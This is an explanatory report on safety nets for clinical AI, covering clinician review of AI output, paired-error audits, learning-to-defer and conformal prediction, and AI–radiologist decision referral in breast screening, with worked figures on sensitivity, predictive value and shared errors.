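# Safety nets for clinical AI: how checks and clinician oversight affect diagnostic accuracy

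## What a clinical safety net is and how diagnostic accuracy is measured

A clinical safety net is a check that can catch an error by a clinician or an artificial intelligence (AI) system before it affects a patient. Medicine had such checks long before it had AI. In the German breast screening programme, for example, two radiologists read each woman's images independently, and a conference of radiologists settles any case that either finds suspicious. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied this programme in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. AI systems now take part in such checks. Some read scans, while others are language models, which read and write text. A safety net may have one safety layer, such as a physician's review, or several in a row.

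Adding a check may not reduce errors overall, because an alert can lead a clinician to abandon a correct diagnosis as well as to fix a wrong one. To judge a safety net, researchers have to count both kinds of change, so they need a way to establish the correct diagnosis.

### Three places to catch one error

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which a clinician prescribed an antibiotic for an illness that did not need one. The case comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. AI Consult, a language-model safety net inside the clinics' medical record, raised a red alert, and the clinician removed the prescription. In this arrangement the AI checks the clinician, who makes both the first and the final decision and may acknowledge an alert without changing anything.

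The roles can also be reversed, with a clinician checking the AI. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, an experimental Google system that interviews the patient by text. It then drafts a message to the patient and a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and treatment plan. A primary care physician reads the draft beside the full transcript, edits it, and either authorises the message or arranges a follow-up consultation. If the AI had proposed the needless antibiotic, the physician could have removed it before the patient heard of it. Clinician oversight means review by a clinician who has both the authority and the information to change or stop what the AI proposes, so signing drafts without access to the patient's answers does not qualify.

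Software can also check the AI. In g-AMIE, a separate program called the guardrail agent screens every reply during the interview and can remove any diagnosis or treatment advice meant for that patient. If the interviewing system recommended an antibiotic, for example, the guardrail could delete the recommendation without a human reading it. The guardrail checks only for the presence of such advice, not whether it is sound, so the physician must still judge whether the diagnosis in the draft note is correct.

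None of the three arrangements can catch a shared error, a case that both the clinician and the AI get wrong. For this reason, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) argue in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that a check reduces error only to the extent that it fails on different cases from the clinician or AI it is checking. Clinicians may also accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which is called automation bias.

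### Review before action, after action and by sample

The timing of a review determines whom it can protect. In a pilot under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, an AI system at Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic, renews existing prescriptions for stable patients. A licensed clinician reviews the first 250 requests before the refill goes through. The next 1,000 are reviewed after the refill, and from then on reviewers check a random sample each month.

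Review before action can stop an error from reaching the patient, but it takes a clinician's time on every case. Review after action is too late to prevent the error, though a clinician may still limit the harm by phoning the patient or cancelling the next refill. Sampling leaves most individual errors uncorrected but gives an estimate of how often errors occur. That estimate is weak when errors are rare. If an AI made a serious mistake in one case in 500 and an auditor read 100 random cases a month, the auditor would find no serious mistakes in about four months out of five.

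Strictly speaking, only review before action is a safety net for the patient whose case is being reviewed. The other two protect later patients, if someone acts on the findings. This distinction matters more as AI recommendations become too numerous for clinicians to read one by one. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, expect health systems to move towards having clinicians audit AI systems instead of reviewing every output.

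### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test or reader correctly identifies. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test or reader correctly clears. Both are measured against a reference standard. *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reports on diagnostic accuracy (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), defines this standard as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present. It can be a biopsy for a suspicious breast lesion, but it may have to be a panel of experts where no such test exists.

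A patient with a positive result usually wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct. Suppose 1,000 women attend breast screening, 6 of them have cancer, and the reader has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The reader finds 90% of the 6 cancers, which is 5.4 on average, and wrongly flags 10% of the 994 healthy women, which is about 99.

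| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader raises an alarm | 5.4 | 99.4 | 104.8 |
| Reader clears the woman | 0.6 | 894.6 | 895.2 |
| Total | 6 | 994 | 1,000 |

Of roughly 105 alarms, 5.4 are cancers, so the positive predictive value is about 5%. In general terms, where prevalence is the share of people who have the disease:

positive predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [(prevalence × sensitivity) + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

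Many people, including doctors, mistakenly expect a figure near 90%. According to *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, studies have repeatedly found that most physicians cannot calculate a positive predictive value, and that counting people, as in the table, makes the reasoning easier than working with percentages.

The figure is low because the disease is rare. In a clinic where 60 of every 1,000 women had cancer, the same reader would find 54 cancers and raise 94 false alarms, so more than a third of the alarms would be correct. Serious errors are also rare in most clinical work, so even if a safety net's alert system is accurate, most of its alerts may be false. Korom and colleagues report from testing that clinicians may begin to ignore alerts when the threshold for raising them is too low.

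Screening programmes check alarms to filter out false ones. Among the 461,818 women in the German study, screened with or without AI, about 118 per 1,000 went to the consensus conference, close to the 105 alarms in the example. The conference dismissed nearly two-thirds of these alarms and recalled 42 women per 1,000 for further tests. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 6.2 per 1,000, or 14.9% of those recalled. The 6.2 excludes any women with cancer whom the conference did not recall.

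A test's measured sensitivity can depend heavily on which cancers the reference standard counts. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran a Google system on stored mammograms from 115,973 British women. They counted every cancer found within 39 months, including interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, and cancers found at the next screen three years later. The AI had a sensitivity of 54%, against 44% for the first human reader. When the researchers counted only cancers detected at the original screening, the AI's sensitivity on the same scans rose to 91%. This narrower count leaves out the cancers that the screening radiologists missed, which are the cases where a safety net can help most.

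Bossuyt and colleagues add that a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had. They also note that the gain in accuracy from combining tests can be more informative than the accuracy of one test. That gain is what matters for a safety net, because an AI with modest accuracy may still be useful if it finds what the clinician misses. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and co-authors, 2025) has since extended the checklist with 18 new or modified items, including how developers handled their data.

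### Errors of omission and commission

A mammogram reader gives one answer per woman, but a language model that advises on a patient may recommend a dozen things, and counting right and wrong diagnoses does not capture what can go wrong. Wu and colleagues distinguish errors of commission (recommending something inappropriate) from errors of omission (leaving out something the patient needs). In their example of an uncomplicated urinary infection, good advice includes a urine test, a standard antibiotic and an explanation of when to come back. Prescribing opioids for the pain would be an error of commission, and failing to order the urine test would be an error of omission.

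To provide a standard for scoring real advice, physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions across 100 cases on a scale from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action with a score of 7 or more counts as an omission, and recommending one with a score of 3 or less counts as a commission. Omissions lower an adviser's sensitivity, and commissions lower its positive predictive value.

Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in the AI advice. These are harder for clinicians to catch, because a physician who reviews a draft line by line will see a dangerous drug, but nothing on the page shows that a test is missing. The share may be somewhat inflated, since the automated grader often counted an action as missing when the text implied it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. Recommending no action at all is also an omission, and a hypothetical adviser who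 did so had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 24.6% for the worst AI system.

### Accuracy, notes, treatment and outcomes

A thorough note does not ensure a correct diagnosis, which in turn does not ensure safe treatment, and studies of safety nets measure different steps in this process. Process measures record what clinicians did, such as the history they wrote down, the diagnosis they entered, the drugs they prescribed or the women they recalled after screening. Patient outcomes are what happened to people afterwards, such as recovery, disability or death. In breast screening, the interval cancer rate is close to a patient outcome. *Test performance metrics for breast, cervical, colon, and lung cancer screening*, a systematic review, found the recall rate in all 11 breast screening guidelines it covered and the interval cancer rate in seven.

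The Penda study shows how much these measures can differ. Independent physicians rated notes from a sample of visits and found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. When Penda phoned patients about a week after their visits, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had AI Consult did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

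The physicians who rated visits for errors saw only the notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones, so better documentation may account for part of the improvement. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed on whether it contained a diagnostic error. Their agreement was 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Patients' behaviour is also an imperfect guide. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9% against 12.3%), probably because they had got the medicine they came for. A safety net that stops needless antibiotics could therefore look worse on this measure while improving care.

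### What each kind of study can show

Most evidence on medical AI begins with researchers running the AI on stored scans or records and comparing its answers with what later became known. This method is cheap and safe, and it can cover enough patients to include rare diseases. It cannot show how a clinician would have reacted to the AI. Eisemann and colleagues point out that it also leaves some flags unresolved, because nobody sent a woman for further tests at the time if only the AI flagged her mammogram. Long follow-up helps with this, and it allowed Kelly and colleagues to show that their system had flagged a quarter of the later interval cancers.

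In a simulation, actors play patients from a script. The scriptwriters choose the illness, so researchers know the correct diagnosis and can put the same patient before an AI and a human clinician. Vedadi and colleagues used 60 such scenarios. The AI can make a dangerous mistake without hurting anyone, but an actor with a prepared history may be easier to interview than a sick and frightened person.

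Controlled experiments examine the clinician's judgement. Participants work through fixed cases with and without AI, in a random order or in randomly assigned groups. Wu and colleagues, for example, gave 101 physicians six cases each, two without AI, two with a chatbot and two with any resource they liked. Researchers can also plant wrong advice and see who notices, which they could not do with real patients. However, participants know that they are in a study, and they don't face the pressure of other patients waiting.

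Before an AI is used in care, a hospital can run a silent trial, in which the AI works on live cases but nobody treating the patient sees its output. Kelly and colleagues did this at 12 screening sites. The AI flagged 11% to 12% of women, more than twice the first reader's rate, because its threshold had been set using scans from around 2016 and the 2023 images differed. The researchers reset the threshold after about two weeks. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a 2026 review, describes this kind of check as the proper use of silent evaluation, which tests whether data arrive reliably and whether the number of alerts is manageable. A silent trial cannot show whether seeing the output would change what clinicians do.

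In supervised use, the AI's advice reaches real patients, but a clinician reviews each case before anyone acts on it. Studies of supervised use reveal practical failures and give a first measure of how often the reviewer has to intervene. Their safety results reflect the AI and the reviewer together, so a clean safety record is little evidence of how the AI would perform alone.

Observational studies of routine care can include many patients under ordinary working conditions, but the groups they compare may differ from the start. In the German study, radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination. The raw recall rate was higher in the AI group, at 44.5 per 1,000 women against 38.4. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the readers and the mix of cases, the rate was slightly lower in the AI group, at 37.4 against 38.3. The adjustment may well be right, but whether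 AI use is associated with more or fewer recalls depends on it.

A randomised trial in routine care avoids this problem by assigning the AI to patients, clinicians or clinics at random. Apart from the AI, the groups should then differ only by chance. But even a randomised trial needs a very large number of patients to detect a difference in their outcomes. To have an 80% chance of confirming a real difference like the one in Penda's follow-up calls, 4.3% against 3.8%, a trial would need answers from about 24,000 patients in each group, whereas Penda had fewer than 8,000.

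## How a second check removes or adds errors in theory

Before a trial, researchers can use simple arithmetic to estimate how much a second check could achieve. The result depends on how often both parties err on the same patients and how often wrong advice changes a correct decision to an incorrect one.

### The shared-error rate of two readers

Suppose a clinician errs on a share p1 of cases and an AI on a share p2. If their errors were independent, the AI would be just as likely to err on cases the clinician got wrong as on those the clinician got right, and both would be wrong on a share p1 × p2 of cases. For a clinician with a 9.5% error rate and an AI with a 7.5% error rate, that share would be 0.095 × 0.075, or about 0.71%.

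Errors are seldom independent, because some patients are harder to diagnose than others. Statisticians allow for this with a covariance, which is the gap between the actual shared rate and the rate under independence. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* expresses the chance that two tests both miss a disease in this way, as the product of their miss rates plus a covariance. *Comparison of Two Bayesian Methods* then rescales the covariance into a correlation, ρ, which is easier to compare between pairs of tests. For two readers, this gives:

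shared-error rate = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

The errors are independent when ρ is 0 and fall on the same cases more often than chance would predict when it is positive. For the clinician and AI above, the square root is about 0.077, so a correlation of 0.10 adds 0.77 percentage points and raises the shared errors from 0.71% to 1.48%. This correlation, which would count as weak in most fields, roughly doubles the shared errors because the product of two small error rates is tiny.

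Correlation has a milder effect on how many of the clinician's errors the AI could catch. Among 1,000 patients, the clinician makes 95 errors. The AI would be right on 88 of those cases if the two made errors independently, and on 80 if their errors had a correlation of 0.10. That correlation would raise the number of remaining errors from 7 to 15, even if the clinician and AI settled every disagreement correctly.

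### The paired-error audit

Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure this overlap on its own patients before it adopts a language model. Clinicians first record a diagnosis and plan without seeing the AI's answer. Evaluators then run a fixed version of the model on the same information and score both against a reference standard chosen in advance. Every case falls into one of four cells. In their hypothetical example of 1,000 cases, 8.0% are clinician-only errors, 6.0% are AI-only errors and 1.5% are shared errors:

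| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The AI could correct the diagnosis for the 80 patients whom only the clinician got wrong. For the 60 whom only the AI got wrong, a clinician who trusts it may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Neither can correct the other on the 15 shared errors, which are 2.1 times as many as expected if their errors were independent. Overall accuracy doesn't show how these errors overlap. Amoei and colleagues give the example of two models with 90% accuracy, one of which repeats the clinicians' mistakes while the other corrects them.

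When a question has more than two possible answers, a clinician and an AI can give different wrong answers, and their disagreement may still prompt someone to look again. Amoei and colleagues would send every disagreement to a second, independent clinician. In their example, that means at least 140 extra reviews per 1,000 patients, so the safety net would take considerable staff time.

Before the audit, the hospital sets thresholds for two go/no-go decisions. The model must be accurate enough and share few failures with clinicians. The harm from AI-only errors must also stay manageable, and clinicians must keep their independent judgement. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting the model if the shared-error rate exceeds 1.2 times the rate expected if the AI and clinicians erred independently, with a tighter limit for cases where errors could cause serious harm. In the example, the limit is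 about 0.86%. The observed rate is 1.5%, and its 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 2.5% lies entirely above the limit, so the hospital would reject the model. If the interval had included the limit, the hospital would have had to review more cases or restrict the AI to some kinds of patient.

An audit of 1,000 cases can be enough to reject an AI but is almost never enough to approve one. Even if the errors were independent, an audit of that size would find about seven shared errors on average, and the whole confidence interval would fall below 0.86% only if the audit found two or fewer. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a pair with independent errors would pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could establish the correct diagnosis for 20,000 patients just to test one product. The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli described a more extreme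 version of this problem for life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that when failures are extremely rare, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

Independence may also be too strict a standard. The AI in the example doesn't meet it, yet is correct in 80 of the 95 cases the clinician got wrong. A hospital might reasonably care more about whether clinicians would accept those 80 corrections without also accepting the 60 mistakes.

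The audit's first stage can't show that, because the clinicians and the AI work separately. Their errors may become more alike once they work together. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial, in which the model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician and 3% when it answered first. They therefore want hospitals to repeat the audit with clinicians using the AI. In October 2026 they knew of no published four-cell audit of a language model and unaided clinicians on a hospital's own cases.

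### Why separate readers make the same mistakes

Software engineers once hoped to make critical programs safer by having several teams write the same program separately and using the output that most versions agreed on. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 test cases before entering the experiment. They then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs.

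Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and if they had failed independently, this would have happened on about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some of the programmers had made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points lie on a line, they tested for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot that 180 degrees also counts.

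Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to the same fault. They cautioned that they had tested only one application and that redundancy might still work, though less well than the theory of independent failures predicts. Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

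Two readers who don't influence each other can still make errors on the same patients more often than chance would predict, because some patients are harder for both to diagnose. Suppose 90% of patients are easy to diagnose and each reader errs on 5% of them, while 10% are hard and each reader errs on half. Each reader's overall error rate is 9.5%. If their errors were independent across all patients, both would err on 0.9% of patients. In this example, both err on 2.7%, and nearly all of those are hard cases.

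Repeating the same test is an extreme case. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) examined 1,309 patients who took a stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test found 9 of 10 cancers. The second also missed the remaining one, so the combined sensitivity stayed at 90%, rather than the 99% expected if the tests had failed independently. The repeat also raised false alarms in another 37 of every 1,000 people without cancer. With only ten cancers, the sensitivity estimate is very uncertain, but the result is a reason not to count a second run of the same AI as a check.

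The errors of humans and AI systems probably overlap less than that. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which language models' errors differed more from physicians' errors than from each other's. Breast screening provides some evidence of this too. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers that either the AI or the human readers had missed. The cancers that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that the human readers missed. The study included only cases of disagreement, so it can't show how common shared misses are.

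Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, examined whether AI tends to miss the same cancers as radiologists. They used cancers from an Australian programme in which two radiologists read every mammogram, and a panel judged which cancers had been visible at an earlier screen but missed. The better of two AI models had a sensitivity of 83.0% on these missed cancers, against 89.5% on the other cancers that screening had detected. So the cancers that radiologists missed were also harder for the AI to detect, but it could still find many of them.

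A designer should therefore improve an AI on the cases where clinicians need it. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) shows this with made-up but realistic numbers for a reader whose computer aid marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The reader misses 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the aid's misses tenfold on easy cases, which are 90% of the total, lowers the reader's miss rate only to 18.7%, because readers find most easy cancers without help. The same improvement on the hard cases alone lowers it to 17.1%. Even with an aid that never failed, it would be 16.6%, since readers sometimes dismiss a correct mark.

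### How a check adds errors

The benefit of a safety net depends on five quantities. Let e be the clinician's error rate without help, s the share of those errors that the AI flags, and a the adherence to correct flags. Let f be the rate at which the AI gives wrong advice on cases the clinician had right, and b the share of that wrong advice that the clinician adopts. Then:

error afterwards = e − e·s·a + (1 − e)·f·b

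The middle term is the errors that the safety net removes, and the last term is the errors it adds. Suppose a clinician misdiagnoses 100 of 1,000 patients (e = 10%). The AI flags 60 of these errors (s = 60%), and the clinician corrects 30 of them (a = 50%). Of the 900 patients whom the clinician diagnosed correctly, the AI gives wrong advice on 45 (f = 5%), and the clinician adopts it for 18 (b = 40%). The error rate falls only from 10% to 8.8%, although the AI flagged most of the errors and rarely gave wrong advice when the clinician was right.

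The same AI can help one group of clinicians and harm another. This table keeps the other illustrative numbers fixed and changes only the clinician's error rate:

| Error rate without AI | Errors removed per 1,000 | Errors added per 1,000 | Error rate with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 16 | 15.6% |
| 10% | 30 | 18 | 8.8% |
| 5% | 15 | 19 | 5.4% |
| 2% | 6 | 20 | 3.4% |

The AI adds more errors than it removes when the clinician's own error rate is below about 6%. Results from a trial among inexperienced clinicians may therefore not apply well to specialists. But specialists might also be better at rejecting wrong advice, which would lower b and change this threshold.

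Clinicians' ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice matters as much as the AI's accuracy. In the audit example, a clinician who adopted the AI's answer in every disagreement would fix 80 errors and add 60, ending with the AI's own 75 errors per 1,000. A clinician who adopted a random half of those answers would end with 85. To do better than the AI alone, the clinician has to accept correct advice more often than wrong advice. Accepting 80% of the correct advice and 20% of the wrong advice would leave 43 errors per 1,000.

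The formula counts all errors equally, though an added error may be worse than the one it replaces. It also assumes that clinicians stay as careful as before when no alert appears. If they relax because they expect the AI to catch mistakes, e goes up. An accuracy figure for the AI alone doesn't include these effects or show what a and b are. Researchers can learn a and b only by watching clinicians respond to advice.

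Some researchers have designed their measurements to catch added errors. Common assessment methods can miss cases where a computer aid makes decisions worse, so *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) reanalysed data from 50 professionals who read 180 mammograms with and without an aid. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) describes a way to score clinical oversight of AI that records whether the original error persists and whether a new problem has appeared.

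### Confidence thresholds

Deferral divides cases between the AI and the clinician, whereas in the arrangements so far both consider every case. In the simplest version, called selective prediction, the AI gives each possible diagnosis a probability, decides the case if the highest probability reaches a threshold, and otherwise passes it to a clinician. Decision referral in breast screening is similar in that the AI labels the scans it is confident about and refers the rest.

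A higher threshold usually gives the AI fewer cases and a lower error rate on those it keeps. But the error rate of the whole system also depends on the clinician:

system error = c × (AI's error rate on the cases it keeps) + (1 − c) × (clinician's error rate on the deferred cases)

Here c is the share of cases that the AI handles. Suppose it keeps the 700 easiest of 1,000 cases, so c is 0.7, and makes 14 errors, a rate of 2%. The total then depends on how often clinicians err on the other 300. If they err on 9.5% of them, the total is about 43 errors. But these deferred cases are likely to be harder than average, and if clinicians err on 20% of them, the total is 74, one fewer than the AI makes working alone in the audit example. A low error rate on the cases an AI keeps is therefore weak evidence that the whole arrangement is accurate.

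The threshold also determines which kind of error is more common. The systematic review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* pooled retrospective studies, published between 2019 and 2022, of AI reading screening mammograms. As researchers raised the threshold score for a suspicious scan from 3 to 9 in Transpara, a commercial system, the proportion of false positives fell from 72% to 11%. The proportion of false negatives, or missed cancers, rose sixfold, from 0.02% to 0.12%.

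A developer can choose a threshold that guarantees a minimum accuracy on the cases the AI keeps, with a small, stated chance that the guarantee fails. This requires cases with known answers that were held out from training. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) tested the method on skin lesions and tissue slides. As the AI kept fewer cases, the accuracy the method could guarantee eventually fell, because too few held-out cases were left to support the estimate. On the tissue slides, 10,000 held-out images supported higher guarantees than 1,000 did.

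### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold doesn't account for how accurate the clinician is. An AI that is 60% sure of a diagnosis should keep the case if the available clinician gets only half of such cases right, but an AI that is 90% sure should pass the case on if the clinician is right 97% of the time. In learning to defer, developers train the system on cases with both the true answer and the clinician's answer, so that it can estimate who is more likely to be right. *DeferredSeg* (2026) describes the method as an extension of older systems that could only decline to answer, and applies it to individual pixels in medical images, so that an expert might outline only the unclear part of a scan. CoDoC, a deferral system from 2023, also aims to improve the joint accuracy of AI and clinician.

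Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard mathematics. A classifier h gives a diagnosis for case x, and a second function, r, equals 1 if the system defers and 0 if it does not. With y as the true diagnosis and m as the expert's answer, training aims to minimise the average of:

(1 − r(x)) × [h(x) ≠ y] + r(x) × [m ≠ y]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the sum counts the errors of whoever decides. The best rule is to defer to the expert when the expert's chance of being right on a case is at least as high as the AI's. Even this rule cannot fix cases that both get wrong, since it only chooses between their two answers. In the audit example, perfect deferral would still leave errors for the 15 patients whom both got wrong.

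A real clinician's accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop study of 197 radiologists in which specificity on mammograms fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. They built a system that adjusts for such changes and tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tires over the working week. Its AUROC, the chance that a random diseased image gets a higher score than a random healthy one, was 0.837, compared with 0.792 for a system that ignored the time of day.

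The gain in practice may be smaller, because the researchers exaggerated the simulated fatigue to make the methods easier to compare. Their approach also weakens clinician oversight when the system rates the clinician as unreliable, because the AI then takes over more cases. If the rating or the AI is wrong, a person has fewer chances to notice. Mou and colleagues say experts should still be able to override the system.

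Most experiments on learning to defer use simulated experts. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used radiologists' actual readings of 324 chest X-rays, made with and without AI help. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, unaided radiologists 91.9%, and radiologists with AI help 92.3%. Ordinary learning to defer reached 92.0%, the same as the AI alone. When the system had a third option, passing the case to a radiologist along with the AI's advice, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases deferred.

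That is a large gain, and it suggests that an AI could withhold advice that is likely to mislead. But the researchers had to pool the radiologists into one average reader, because different people had read different images. The system also did just as well when its only input was the name of the finding, such as a fracture, so it had apparently learned which findings to give to whom without needing to recognise difficult patients. It is still unknown whether the system would work for a particular radiologist on new patients.

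### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

When an AI's stated confidence is 90%, its diagnosis may be right only 70% of the time. Conformal prediction can correct for this without changing the AI. It replaces the single diagnosis with a set of possible diagnoses, which is larger when the AI is less certain. A clinic could let the AI handle cases where the set contains one diagnosis and refer the rest to a clinician.

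*Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) outlines the usual version of conformal prediction. Developers train the AI on part of the data and set aside another part, the calibration set. They then score how badly the AI's prediction fits the truth in each calibration case, for example as 1 minus the probability the AI gave to the correct diagnosis. With 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 901st smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new patient includes every diagnosis the AI gives a probability of at least 0.15. If the AI gives a patient probabilities of 0.70 for a harmless mole, 0.20 for melanoma and 0.10 for a keratosis, the set contains the mole and the melanoma.

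The set for a new patient then contains the true diagnosis with at least 90% probability. This coverage guarantee holds however poor the AI is, because a poor AI produces larger sets. It requires that the calibration cases and the new cases be exchangeable, which roughly means that shuffling them together would not change their statistical pattern.

A change of patients can break this condition. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that when models for chronic kidney disease were moved from one dataset to a different patient population, coverage fell to between 22% and 25%, against a target of 90%. Two of the models still gave nearly every patient a single answer, and about three-quarters of those confident answers were wrong. With these models, a clinic that deferred only the uncertain cases would have deferred almost nobody.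 The study recommends tracking coverage to detect such changes, which is sensible, but a clinic can calculate coverage only after it learns the true diagnoses.

Mehrtens and colleagues found that coverage also failed on tissue slides from other clinics, and on the original slides when they changed the proportion that showed cancer. The second change is easy to overlook because each image looks ordinary and only the mix of diseases differs. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage there.

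Even without any change, the guarantee holds only on average over all patients. In the skin-lesion experiment, the sets met the overall target but covered common moles too often and melanoma too rarely. A system can reach 90% overall even if it covers dangerous cases poorly, because harmless cases are more common. Calibrating separately for each group of patients can help, and the fatty liver paper cites a dermatology study in which this kept coverage similar across demographic groups. But each group then needs its own calibration cases, which are scarce for rare diseases.

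Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that the guarantee also averages over many possible calibration sets, as though the hospital drew a new one before each use. A real hospital would probably calibrate once and use the result for many patients. In an experiment on colon tissue images with a 90% coverage target, 19% of ten-case calibration sets gave coverage below 85%. This shortfall disappeared with 200 cases.

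Conformal prediction has a further weakness for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a tumour is present. Only a set with a single answer is useful, and the guarantee does not control how often single answers are right. Mehrtens and colleagues give two ways to reach 90% coverage. In the first, 80% of patients get a correct single answer, 10% get a wrong one and 10% get both answers. A clinic that deferred every double answer would do reasonably well. In the second, 90% get both answers and 10% get a wrong single answer, so the AI would be wrong about every patient who was not deferred. They therefore advise against using conformal prediction to choose which cases an AI may decide alone, and recommend the threshold methods that directly control accuracy on those cases.

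## Replaying stored scans with AI and radiologists combined

Breast screening programmes keep their old mammograms, along with what each radiologist decided and which women turned out to have cancer. Researchers can use these records to test a way of combining AI and radiologists without risk to any patient. They run the AI on the old scans and set rules for whether the AI or a radiologist decides each case. For cases assigned to the AI, they use its new answer, and for the rest they look up what the radiologist decided at the time. They then compare the combined decisions with the known outcomes.

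Replaying stored scans can measure how accurate the AI is on the cases it keeps and how accurate radiologists are on the rest. It can't measure how often radiologists would follow the AI's output, because the radiologists in the records never saw it.

### Decision referral and its safety net

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed decision referral and studied it using about 1.2 million German screening examinations from 2007 to 2020. They developed the AI on data from six screening sites, then tested it on 21,667 examinations of other women from those sites and 82,851 from two other sites. Vara, the Berlin company behind the AI, funded the work and employed several of the researchers.

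The AI gives each examination a score between 0 and 1 and sorts the scores using two thresholds. If the score is below the lower threshold, the AI confidently classifies the scan as normal and fills in a normal report for the radiologist. If the score falls between the thresholds, the radiologist reads the scan as usual, without seeing the AI's assessment.

A score above the upper threshold means the AI has classified the scan as suspicious with high confidence. The radiologist still reads the scan without seeing the AI's result, and a warning appears only if the radiologist clears it. This warning is the safety net. It comes after the radiologist's reading so that the AI doesn't influence their first opinion.

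Leibig and colleagues chose the thresholds on a separate set of scans. In their main configuration, 97% of cancers scored above the lower threshold and 98% of normal scans scored below the upper one. The AI would therefore wrongly clear about 3% of cancers, and about 2% of healthy women would have scores high enough to set off a warning. The results at the two new sites were:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Normal scans the AI clears |
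|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Combination, main configuration | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Combination, set to save the most work | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Combination, set to find the most cancers | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 60 have a cancer that screening can find. The radiologist alone would find about 52 of the cancers and raise 656 false alarms. The AI alone would find 51 cancers and raise 865 false alarms. The main combination of the two would find 54 cancers and raise 567 false alarms.

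An AI that is worse than the radiologist overall can still improve the result because it decides only the cases it is good at. At the new sites, its AUROC was 0.951 on all scans but 0.982 on those where it was confident. Its warnings catch cancers the radiologist missed, and its normal reports prevent false alarms they would have raised.

These figures assume that the radiologist accepts every normal report and every warning, including the wrong ones. A radiologist could do better by rejecting the AI's mistakes, or worse by dismissing correct warnings.

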